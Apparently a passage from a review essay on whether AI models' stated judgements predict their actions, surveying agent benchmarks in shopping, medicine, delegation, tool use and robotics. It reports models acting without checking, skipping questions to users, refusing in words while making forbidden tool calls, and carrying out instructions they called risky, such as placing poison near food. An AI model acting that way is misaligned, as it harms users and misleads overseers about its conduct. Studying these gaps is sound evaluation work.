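These trials did not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the more even comparison included 33 cases with a missing record. When the models had to find the evidence, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code made five errors across all 99 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex made six, so they misjudged at most five and six of those 33 cases, respectively. The stronger models may therefore handle missing evidence much better, at least when "defer" is one of the possible answers.

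### The harness changes how a model fails

GLM-5.2 had almost the same success rate on single-action cases in both of its harnesses (32.1% in ZCode and 31.3% in the shared harness), but it failed in different ways. In ZCode, it acted too early in 66% of all runs and failed to act in 1%. In the shared harness, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%. The difference matters because a shop would much rather have an agent that leaves a refund undone than one that issues it without checking.

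Even when the choice of harness makes little difference to a model's total, it can change which cases the model succeeds on. Lin and colleagues counted a case as a success if at least two of its three runs succeeded. Qwen3.8-Flash's results differed between the two harnesses on 134 of the 570 interactive cases. It succeeded on 75 of these only in its family's harness and on 59 only in the shared one. If a model's success on a case doesn't reliably carry over between harnesses, its advice on that case is unlikely to be a reliable guide to what it will do in either.

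These totals are unlikely to be just noise. Across repeated runs, the standard deviation of each pairing's overall success rate on the interactive cases was less than one percentage point.

### Doctors' notes and doctors' orders

SafeActBench uses invented cases. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts 100 tasks from real consultations in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The agent works in a simulated hospital record system that holds altered versions of real patients' records. It has to find the relevant information, decide what to do, order drugs, tests or referrals, and write up its assessment. Physicians reviewed every task, and the tasks take 27 tool calls on average.

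The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 came next with 32%. GPT-5.5's chance of succeeding three times in a row was 28%.

Liu and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at placing orders, it was usually because they had written the correct action in their notes but never entered it in the system. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 assessed a 69-year-old woman with a hormone deficiency and wrote that she needed an urgent referral to a cardiologist, but it never created the referral. A doctor who received this note as advice could have made the referral herself. If everyone assumes that the agent has already made it, the patient never gets an appointment.

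In the same run, the model made a worse mistake by misidentifying the form of the patient's deficiency and recommending a drug that she didn't need and that could have harmed her. This mistake would have made the advice worse too.

Reasoning errors were the most common kind. Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints, and on average 50% of the failed ones concerned clinical reasoning, 19% carrying out actions, 18% documentation and 12% finding data. These shares depend partly on how many checkpoints of each kind there were, but they suggest that the agents would still make many of their errors if they only gave advice. The two leading models' reasoning errors were mostly omissions, such as a missing dose or monitoring plan, and seldom outright wrong conclusions.

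GPT-5.5 seems to lead partly because it investigates more thoroughly, which fits the pattern in SafeActBench. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Claude Opus 4.6. But looking things up only helps if the model can interpret what it finds. Kimi-K2.6 made as many calls as GPT-5.5 and completed only 17% of the tasks.

*PhysicianBench* doesn't test models' advice on the same cases without tools, so it can't measure the gap between their scores for advising and acting. Its low scores may not be due to acting itself, because long tasks are also hard for models that only give advice. In *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), models guided a simulated person through 120 household and workplace tasks. The model sees what the person sees and gives instructions, while a second AI model plays the person and decides how to follow them. The simulated person completed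 every task with perfect guidance, but the success rate was 42% with guidance from Claude Fable 5.1, the best of 12 models.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85% on tasks that depended on a single decision, such as which of two suppliers was cheaper, but only 20% on tasks that needed step-by-step guidance. The model never acted in either case. So when a test compares one-off judgements with long stretches of action, some of the gap in scores may come from having to keep track of a changing situation, which an adviser may also have to do.

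### Asking before acting

An agent needs some sense of when to check with its user, as well as the skill to carry out a task. If asked to tidy up a folder, it can reasonably move an unwanted file to the trash, but it should probably ask before deleting the file for good. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 48 such scenarios, both as judges and as actors. As judges, the models saw a proposed action and chose whether to take it, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. As actors, they received the task and simulated tools, and could ask the user questions at any point.

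All ten models asked the user less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, choosing to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but only 4.2% of its attempts at the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 also asked less when acting, so the drop is not limited to small or old models.

*DelegationBench* also provides some of the best evidence on whether a model's judgement of a case predicts what it does in that case. Each model judged each scenario several times, and every model was more likely to make the proposed tool call in scenarios where it approved the action more often. The correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.75. Squaring them shows that approval rates account for between 17% and 56% of the variation in how often a model made the call.

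Pochampally does not claim that acting causes models to ask less. The actors didn't see the proposed action, had to come up with their own, answered in a different format and weren't given any mention of permission. Any of these differences could matter, because even the judgements could depend heavily on how the question was presented. When Pochampally put the same question in five equivalent ways, the share of cases in which the model chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, but only 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

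It is also unclear how often the models should have asked. Three computer science students labelled all 156 scenarios and agreed unanimously on only 79. An agent that asks less often than it judged it should may be careless, or its judgements may have been too cautious, since users probably don't want to approve every trivial step.

Written rules removed most of the difficulty. Pochampally gave three of the models a policy that specified when to act and when to ask, and they were 97% to 100% accurate. They also made the right choice at all 17 decision points adapted from the simulated shop in *τ-bench*, where they had working tools. A shop that wants an agent to ask before refunding more than $100 should therefore put that rule in the agent's instructions instead of relying on the caution it shows in conversation.

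### Refusing in words and in actions

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and usually test this by reading the models' replies. Refusing depends more on a model's dispositions than its skill, since the model could carry out the request. But replies and actions can differ here too, because a model that refuses to help in a chat window may still do the harmful thing when it has tools.

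In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in February 2026. They gave the models simulated tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and medicine, and asked for things the rules forbade. They then checked whether the model had attempted a forbidden tool call and whether its final reply contained a refusal. All six models sometimes attempted a forbidden call and refused in the final reply of the same interaction. Even when they were told to verify that each action was authorised, the models did this in 219 of roughly 4,500 interactions, or about 5%.

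The overlap was much larger for some models and instructions. When the instructions encouraged the use of tools, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 final replies, but it had also attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those interactions (79%). The share was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the safety instructions, the share ranged from 1% to 31% across the six models.

Some of these refusals may have been partly sincere. The model writes its final reply after the tool calls, so it might open a confidential record, realise what it contains and decline to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira score this the same as refusing in words while doing what the user wanted. They argue that the query is already a violation, which is fair for a confidential record, though opening one is less serious than handing its contents to someone else. Their main comparison is between what a model says and what it does within one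 interaction, so it doesn't establish what the model would have said in an ordinary chat.

Comparisons between models can also mislead, because a model can seem safe if it seldom uses its tools. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls 80% of the time, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models, but it made no tool calls at all in 74% of its interactions. Among interactions with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A model that seems safe because it seldom uses tools may not stay that way once a company gives it work that requires them.

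Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, came closer to a matched comparison. They wrote two versions of each harmful request with the same aim, one for ordinary chat and one for a model with tools. Fixed rules classed a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or lacked a required approval. Under ordinary prompting, five open models each made unsafe tool calls on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat.

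To tell whether a refusal in chat is a useful signal, one needs both those percentages and the rate of unsafe calls among the requests that the model did not refuse. Gupta and colleagues don't give this rate, but it follows from their overall rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a refusal in chat | Unsafe call after no refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
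| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In all five models, an unsafe call was less likely if the model had refused the request in chat. For Llama and Gemma, a refusal roughly halved the risk. For Qwen3-14B, it lowered the risk only from 62% to 52%, so that model's refusals were a poor guide to its actions.

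Command R 7B looks safest mostly because it rarely used its tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used its tools less than the other models on harmless requests, where a call would have been useful.

The wording of the requests changed along with the mode. The chat versions never mentioned tools, while the other versions told the model to use particular ones. A model might therefore have been responding to the more direct instruction, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the failures to the tools alone. The five models they tested are also fairly small or old, and none is close to the current frontier.

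Instructions made a large difference in this study too. Compared with a neutral system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), one that stressed safety reduced the share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. A company that tests refusals in chat would therefore need to repeat the test with the tools and system prompt it plans to use.

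## When a model knows the better choice, does it make it?

In SafeActBench, models most often failed because they acted before looking up the facts. But a model can also choose badly when it has every fact it needs, and even when it has worked out which action is better. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. Tests of advice measure only whether a model knows the better choice, so if the gap is large, good advice is weak evidence that the model will act well, even in a single decision with complete information.

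Some early examples come from *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), which tested language models on six games, including NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. The models often walked out of the dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game. When the researchers asked about this in a separate conversation, the models correctly answered that leaving means instant death. They also identified rotten food as potentially deadly, but often died from eating it.

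These were models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most of them had to name each move without reasoning first. The comparison is also uneven, because asking what happens if you leave the first level points the model to the relevant fact about NetHack, while during play it has to recall the danger unprompted. Its answer shows that it has the knowledge, but it may not have recalled it when it chose to leave.

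### Computing the best choice and making another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test, in which the model reasoned and acted in the same reply. The test was a bandit task, named after slot machines. The model faces several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own unknown average, and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. It has to divide them between the button that has given the best rewards so far and others that may be better.

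A standard algorithm, the upper confidence bound (UCB), strikes this balance by giving each button a score. In a common version,

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. Untried buttons go first. Suppose red has averaged 0.5 over 20 presses and blue 0.4 over two. Red scores 1.06 and blue 2.16, so the algorithm presses blue, because two presses are too few to write it off.

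Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if its scores ranked the right button highest, which happened 87% of the time. In those cases, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58%, it pressed the highest-scoring of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). However, the researchers identified the top button from the model's scores themselves, so the model may have calculated every score without identifying the highest.

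The model's main weakness was sticking to familiar buttons. Without the algorithm, it tried only about 65% of the ten buttons in 50 presses. When software pressed every button once at the start, the model came close to matching the algorithm, so it could choose well between buttons whose results it had seen.

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 on the rewards that their own choices earned. Both then came closer to the reward they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of buttons the 2B model tried also rose by 12 percentage points. A bonus for pressing new buttons during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. But the 87% and 21% figures come from the 27B model, which the researchers did not train, so these results are only indirect evidence that training closes the gap between a correct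 calculation and the choice that follows it.

### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* covers much newer models and a wider range of decisions. Its 19,663 test cases come from simulated households, text games, customer service, tool use, web browsing and coding. In each case, the model chose the next action from a list. It also answered separate questions about the same moment, such as whether the last action had succeeded or whether the policy allowed a certain step. Of the 18 systems tested, 17 were fast ones that pick an option without writing any reasoning. The other was GPT-6.1, which reasons first.

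For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in cases where the system answered every factual question correctly. These systems got all the facts right in most cases, so most of their errors would fall there even if getting the facts right made no difference to how they acted. It is more informative to compare how often they acted wrongly when they got every fact right with how often they did so when they got at least one wrong.

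| System | Cases with all facts right | Wrong action when all facts were right | Wrong action when a fact was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94% | 11% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89% | 17% | 32% |
| Clef-27B | 83% | 20% | 32% |
| JEV | 83% | 21% | 38% |

A system that had the facts right was much less likely to act wrongly, though it still did so fairly often. When GPT-6.1 had the facts right but chose an action marked wrong, that action was as good as the official answer in 34% to 96% of cases, depending on which of three simulators was used.

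It is also unclear whether the model knew enough to choose. If two situations give the same answers to every factual question but call for different actions, correct answers can't settle the choice. The study therefore used 1,200 cases built so that the facts do settle it. Each case has four rules in a fixed order, and the model must apply the first one that fits. Each case's history establishes eight facts, of which only four matter.

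JEV, a commercial decision model, read the relevant facts almost perfectly and chose perfectly when it received only those facts. But when it had to find them in the history and choose in one go, it got 79% right. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. In another 103, it acted on something true but irrelevant. GPT-6.1 got 93% right, and most of its errors involved a misread fact. It chose wrongly despite having all four facts right in only 26 of the 1,200 cases, or about 2%. In the cleanest version of the test, the gap between reading the facts correctly and choosing correctly nearly disappears for a strong model that reasons before it acts.

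Results from household tasks are harder to interpret, because the facts alone don't determine what to do next. On 644 household decisions, giving JEV a list of the relevant facts raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points, while telling it the next sub-goal (such as fetching an object or taking it to an appliance) raised it by 16. When asked, JEV named the right sub-goal only 67% of the time, so in many cases it had no good plan. Clef-27B named the right one 89% of the time, and nearly half of its errors came after it had answered every factual question and the sub-goal question correctly. That pattern fits a knowing-doing gap much better than JEV's results do.

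GPT-6.1 showed almost the reverse, choosing the right action 95% of the time but giving the expected answer to the sub-goal question only 35% of the time. It may have divided up the task in a different but equally good way. Either way, a tester who relied on its sub-goal answers would have badly underestimated how well it acted.

In the customer-service cases, the researchers changed one field in a record so that the policy required a different action. Four systems, including JEV and Clef-27B, answered every factual question about the changed records correctly, but switched to the new action in only 22% to 57% of the 83 cases that allowed a comparison. A model like this might correctly report that an order is past the refund deadline and then refund it anyway.

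### Knowing the problem without knowing the remedy

In longer tasks, researchers sometimes take a model's diagnosis of a problem as evidence that it knows about it. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six kinds of problem could arise, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, and the models saw only noisy signs of them in weekly reports. Shipping a unit by sea cost $4 and took three weeks, air freight cost $15, and each sale lost to a stock shortage cost $20. The models had to give written reasons for every order, so the researchers could check whether they had noticed each problem.

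A low score on such a task could mean that the model misread the situation or that it responded badly. To separate these, Deb and Krishnan built a reference policy that sees the same reports as the model. Each week it updates the probability of every hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the option that is cheapest on average. They also ran a simple rule that tops up stock to a fixed level and ignores all warning signs. A model's skill is then

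skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of model) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference policy).

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore saved $562 compared with the simple rule, while the reference policy saved $2,169, which gives Claude Sonnet 5 a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26. The table gives results over 50 scenarios.

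| Model | Problems noticed | Average skill | Problem weeks that ended in a shortage despite a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

All four models detected most problems, usually in the week they began. Two of them still did worse on average than a rule that doesn't detect problems. Those two also diagnosed problems slightly faster than the two better models, so skill at diagnosis didn't predict which model would manage the stock best.

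The last column is harder to interpret. For all four models, shortages were more common in weeks when the model had diagnosed the problem than in weeks when it had missed it (26% against 14% for GPT-5.4). Severe problems are easier to notice but also more likely to cause shortages, so Deb and Krishnan don't rank the models on this column. The reference policy also has an advantage because it uses the true odds of each problem starting and ending, whereas the models had only a verbal description. Each model played each scenario only once.

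The models' written reasons suggest that they made opposite mistakes. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 5 had run out of stock and correctly identified a congested port, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on the way. Those units were stuck behind the congestion. The reference policy kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. In another scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by locking in freight rates, flying in stock and ordering 80 more units, although 117 were already in transit and weekly demand was about 20. It was still paying for these decisions long after the canal reopened.

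In these cases, the model probably had not identified the better choice. "The port is congested" is a correct diagnosis, but it doesn't determine how much to order. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that it had enough stock coming and acted accordingly. It would presumably have told a manager the same thing that week, so its advice would have been as bad as its action. *STOCKTAKE* mainly separates skill at diagnosis from skill at choosing a response, and an adviser may need both.

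### Asking can change what the model does

A test of advice poses a question that the model might not otherwise consider. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured how much this can matter. Four small open models first answered a set of sums and a set of factual questions, ten times each, without tools. If any of a model's ten answers to a question was wrong, the researchers counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether the model used it.

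The models' use of tools didn't match their needs on 26.5% to 54.0% of the sums and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. Most of Qwen3-8B's mismatches on sums were unnecessary uses of the calculator, which did little harm. More seriously, Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator and didn't use it on 39% of the sums. Larger models may do better. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) reports that proprietary and reasoning models judge more reliably whether they need a tool.

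In a second version, Cheng and colleagues first asked the model whether a tool was necessary and then told it to answer the original question. Adding the first question changed whether the model used a tool on 18% to 49% of the sums and 21% to 35% of the factual questions. On sums, three of the four models contradicted their own answer about the tool in at most about 5% of cases. So a model that has just given advice tends to follow it, perhaps because the advice is now part of the text it continues.

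But the advice was often wrong. Llama-3.1-8B said for every factual question that it needed no tool and, consistent with those answers, never searched, although it needed help on 28% of the questions. If a company had a model write down a recommendation before each action, its actions would probably match its advice more often, but this would help only to the extent that the recommendations were right. Asking for a recommendation first in a test may also produce behaviour that the model wouldn't show in ordinary work.

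Asking in a separate conversation avoids this influence, but then the answer may draw on information the model never used when it acted. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) raise this problem with their own experiment in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, move around a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it correctly said, in a separate query, that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens.

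The same experiment gives broader evidence that knowing the facts doesn't determine which move the model chooses. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, made it choose a move and asked it six factual questions. They found 682 points where its preferred move had changed, but the correctness of any factual answer had changed at only 14 of them.

### Reading knowledge from inside the model

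Instead of asking a model questions, researchers can look at its activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it works. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would use one. In most of the mismatches they traced, the first probe correctly predicted whether the model needed a tool, but the model did the opposite of what was needed. They conclude that models often recognise when they need a tool but fail to act on it.

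This conclusion seems too strong. A probe can detect anything that correlates with the researchers' labels. Long sums are more likely to need a calculator, so a probe that detected only the length of a sum might appear to detect the model's awareness of its own limits. The probes also did worse on factual questions, where the wording gives little sign of how hard a question is. Cheng and colleagues accept that their evidence for this probe is correlational.

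Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where gpt-oss-20b took itself to be on the grid, and inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value each position. They define the belief-action gap as the value that the model gives up by its choice:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move,

where both expectations use the probes' estimates of the model's beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 when it could reason first. Yet the probes recovered its exact position less often after reasoning (13% of the time, down from 35%). Reasoning apparently brought the model's moves into line with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, and guessing among four directions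 would get 25%.

They also tested whether information that a probe can read controls the action. They found activations near the end of the reasoning that showed how settled the model was on a move. When they altered these to push the model towards a particular direction, it switched as intended in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a random change. Adding one sentence to the written reasoning, saying that the model's second choice was correct, switched the move in 62.5% of cases when the model was almost certain and in every case when it was unsure. A neutral sentence changed the move in about 10% of cases. Other edits to the activations might have worked, but being able to read information from a model evidently doesn't show that the model acts on it.

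### Moving part of the decision into software

When the rules are explicit, a model can supply the facts and ordinary software can make the choice. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* tested this on the 1,200 cases with ordered rules by asking each model narrow factual questions and having a program apply the rules to its answers. JEV's accuracy rose from 79% to 99.6%, and Clef-27B's from 59% to 100%. When JEV was instead shown its own answers and made the choice again itself, its accuracy reached 97%. GPT-6.1 gained almost nothing from seeing its own answers, because they repeated its misreadings. A shop could likewise ask the model whether a charge is a duplicate and whether the deadline has passed, then have a program apply the refund rule.

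Showing a system its own factual answers helps much less when the facts don't determine the action. On a sample of 2,783 ordinary cases, it usually improved a fast system's score by only 2 to 5 points. Listing the questions without the answers produced much of that gain, presumably because the questions directed the system's attention to what mattered.

A probe can also make a narrow decision in the model's place. Cheng and colleagues used their probe to force a tool call when it indicated that one was needed and to block the call otherwise. On new questions, Qwen3-8B's mismatches fell from 42% to 9% on sums and from 30% to 20% on factual questions. This remedy doesn't depend on the model itself using the information that the probe detects.

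For longer tasks, software can make a model follow its own plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then carry it out in an ordinary agent loop. Depending on the model and the tasks, the models completed all the planned steps in order in 12% to 45% of runs on household tasks, coding tasks and one set of web tasks, and in 42% to 68% on a second set of web tasks. On the household tasks, they almost never kept to a plan of eight or more steps. Not every departure is a failure, because the model writes its plan before seeing what the task involves and can sensibly change course later.

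Oota and colleagues then let the model choose among four kinds of plan and built software to enforce each kind. Success rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on coding tasks. The household result probably overstates the benefit of following a plan, because the kind that did best there has the agent carry out several candidate plans and keep the most promising result. That is possible only where failed attempts can be discarded. The models also chose poorly among the kinds of plan. On every set of tasks, each model would have done better by always using whichever single kind worked best.

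## Do good answers about a scene predict good control of a robot or a car?

A robot can have a sound plan and still fail, because it also has to find, reach and grip real objects. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), one of the first papers on connecting a large language model to a robot, measured planning and execution separately. Its system, SayCan, controlled a wheeled robot with one arm and a fixed set of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. A language model estimated how useful each skill would be for the user's request. A second model, trained on robots' attempts, estimated how likely each skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. The system multiplied the two estimates, and the robot performed the skill with the highest product.

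On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the request 74% of the time. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The completion rate fell by 14 percentage points between the two kitchens, but a tester who scored only the plans would have seen a drop of 3.

In those cases, the system chose the right skills but the robot failed to perform them. In more recent experiments, models also failed earlier, by choosing actions that didn't account for dangers they could describe.

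### Recognising a hazard and removing it

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts six kinds of hazard into 30 simulated kitchens: a lit stove burner, a metal or flammable object in the microwave, a phone or book in the sink, an open cabinet, an open fridge, and an object on a dirty floor. It tests eleven vision-language models (which take images as well as text) from the Qwen, Gemma and Gemini families.

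Each model faced the same scenes in two roles. As a judge, it received a robot's goal and its actions so far, and had to identify whether the scene contained a hazard and what it was. Software marked the answer correct if the model answered yes and named the hazard the researchers had inserted. As an actor, the model received the household task itself, such as heating a cup, and had to name the next action, with instructions to deal with any hazard before continuing. It passed if it chose the one action that would remove the hazard and labelled it as hazard removal.

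The researchers ran everything twice, once with only the camera image and once with the image plus an accurate text description of the visible objects. The table gives averages over the six hazards for five of the models.

| Model | Recognised, camera only | Removed, camera only | Recognised, scene described | Removed, scene described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 33.1% | 92.5% | 60.1% |
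| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 41.5% | 20.4% | 77.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 39.5% | 7.3% | 60.8% | 12.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 35.1% | 10.3% | 57.2% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 6.5% | 41.0% | 7.0% |

Compounding errors can't explain these gaps, because at every step the model received the correct history of actions, and the scene then followed a pre-recorded path regardless of the model's choice. Perception errors can't explain the gaps in the last two columns either, because the judge and the actor had the same description. The models also weren't simply bad at choosing actions. In steps without a hazard, Qwen 3 VL 32B picked the expected way of handling an object about 81% of the time.

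Instead, the models tended to carry on with the task. When there was metal in the microwave, 55% of the wrong actions were closing the microwave or turning it on. When there was a phone or book in the sink, 39% were turning on the tap.

Some of the gap probably comes from how strictly the researchers scored the actor. A person holding a potato might put it down before closing the fridge, which is harmless but would count as a failure here. The judge also had an easier job in one respect, because it paid no price for false alarms. With the scene described, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a hazard in 87% of the steps that had none. It still had to name the right hazard to score, so its 92.5% isn't just a habit of saying yes. But a robot that stopped for every such warning would hardly get anything done. (Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran on only 100 examples, because of the cost.)

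The actor and the judge also had different prompts. The actor's was long and explained the robot's abilities, while the judge's was a few sentences. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues retested the nine open models as judges with a long prompt much like the actor's. When the scene was described, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B's recognition of hazards fell from 60.8% to 44.4% with the longer prompt, still far above the 12.3% of hazards it removed. Gemma 3 27B's recognition rose to 50.3%, compared with 7.0% removed. So the difference in prompts accounts for only a small part of the gap between recognizing and removing hazards in these models.

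### Does recognition predict removal in the same scene?

Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also report how often the judge and the actor agreed on a scene, meaning that the model either recognised and removed the hazard or did neither. That figure and the two success rates are enough to calculate how often the model removed hazards it had recognised and how often it removed those it had missed. The table gives the results for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots, when the scene was described to it.

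| Hazard | Recognised | Removed when recognised | Removed when missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal or flammable object in microwave | 90% | 34% | 0% |
| Phone or book in sink | 53% | 35% | 3% |
| Open cabinet | 60% | 25% | 5% |
| Object on dirty floor | 75% | 6% | 21% |
| Open fridge | 90% | 100% | 92% |

(The model recognised nearly every lit burner, which leaves almost no missed cases to compare.)

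For the first three hazards, the model almost never removed a hazard it had missed, and it removed only a quarter to a third of those it had recognised. Its answers therefore predicted failure much more reliably than success. For the dirty floor and the fridge, they were of little use for predicting either.

A model may fail to act on a hazard it can recognise because it doesn't take the hazard into account while working on its task. To test this, Torres-Fonseca and colleagues had one copy of each open model act as judge and passed its answer to a second copy, which chose the action. Qwen 3 VL 32B then removed 71.1% of the microwave hazards, up from 0.7%. Its average over all six hazards rose from 19.7% to 32.5%, still well short of the 57.2% it could recognise. But its success with lit burners fell from 71.2% to 43.7%, so adding a judge can also make a model's actions worse. In ordinary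 use, a judge that raises many false alarms would also interrupt safe work.

### When the actor does better than the judge

With only camera input, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 recognised an open fridge as a hazard in 5.6% of scenes but closed it in 93.5%. Ten of the eleven models did better at closing the fridge than at reporting it. Taken literally, these results would mean that in some scenes those models closed the fridge without recognising it as a hazard.

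More likely, the question was a poor measure of what the models knew. An open fridge spoils food, but few people would call it a safety hazard, and the judge gave credit only to answers that implied it was one. Closing the fridge is also a normal part of fetching something from it, so a model could close it as a matter of routine.

The results from the longer prompt support this explanation. That prompt included an example of a robot dealing with a different hazard, and it raised Qwen 3 VL 32B's recognition of open fridges from the camera alone from 9.5% to 70.6%, so the model could evidently detect the open fridge even without the example. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was not tested this way, but its recognition rose to 90.3% when it was given the text description, while its success at closing the fridge barely changed.

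A model can therefore act better than its low advisory score suggests when the question doesn't match the decision it has to make. Likewise, some of the large gaps in the other direction, where a model advises well but acts badly, may be due more to the question than to the model.

### When the only safe action is to refuse

The models in *SafetyALFRED* are fairly old, and their choices never changed what happened next. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models in a closed loop. They built 91 simulated tabletop scenes in which an instruction can't be carried out safely, such as "close the microwave" when a cat is in the way of the door. A model could refuse the instruction, or control a robot arm by pointing at places in the camera image and choosing actions such as picking up or placing an object. In a separate test, the same model saw the scene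 and the instruction and only answered whether carrying it out would be risky.

The researchers rewrote each instruction in three ways, giving 273 cases per model. They also used twelve scenes without hazards to test whether each model could do this kind of work at all. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Judged risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm | Completed safe tasks |
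|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% | 83.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 69.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

(In the remaining cases, the model failed for some other reason, such as not managing to grip the object.)

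The models' risk judgements are nearly useless for choosing between them. GPT-6 Luna judged more of the instructions risky than Claude Fable 5.2 did, but caused harm more than twice as often. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between judging instructions risky and refusing them is only about 0.2, where 1 means the two scores put the models in the same order and −1 means they put them in reverse order. A low harm rate can also mislead, as Qwen3-VL-235B did little harm mainly because it could hardly do anything.

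The judgement scores probably overstate how well the models recognise danger. Every instruction in that test was dangerous, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%, and Chang and colleagues don't report how often the models raised false alarms. The yes-or-no question also drew attention to the risk, whereas the instructions for controlling the arm never mentioned safety. Still, the gap between judging and acting is too large to dismiss. Accumulated errors don't explain it, because 88% of refusals came before the arm had moved, and a model could usually have refused that early.

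For the leading models, most of the harm came from poisoning. Chang and colleagues counted it as poisoning when the robot put a medicine bottle or cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a baby or a kitten. Claude Fable 5.2 did this in 75% of the poisoning cases, and these incidents made up about four fifths of all the harm it caused. It never caused harm in the scenes involving burns, collisions or electricity.

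When asked, Claude Fable 5.2 evidently considered a closed medicine bottle next to food risky, though some people might not. It judged only about 18 of the 273 instructions safe, so even if all 18 were among the 75 poisoning cases, it judged at least 57 of those risky. It caused harm in 56 of the 75, so it carried out at least 38 instructions that it had itself called risky.

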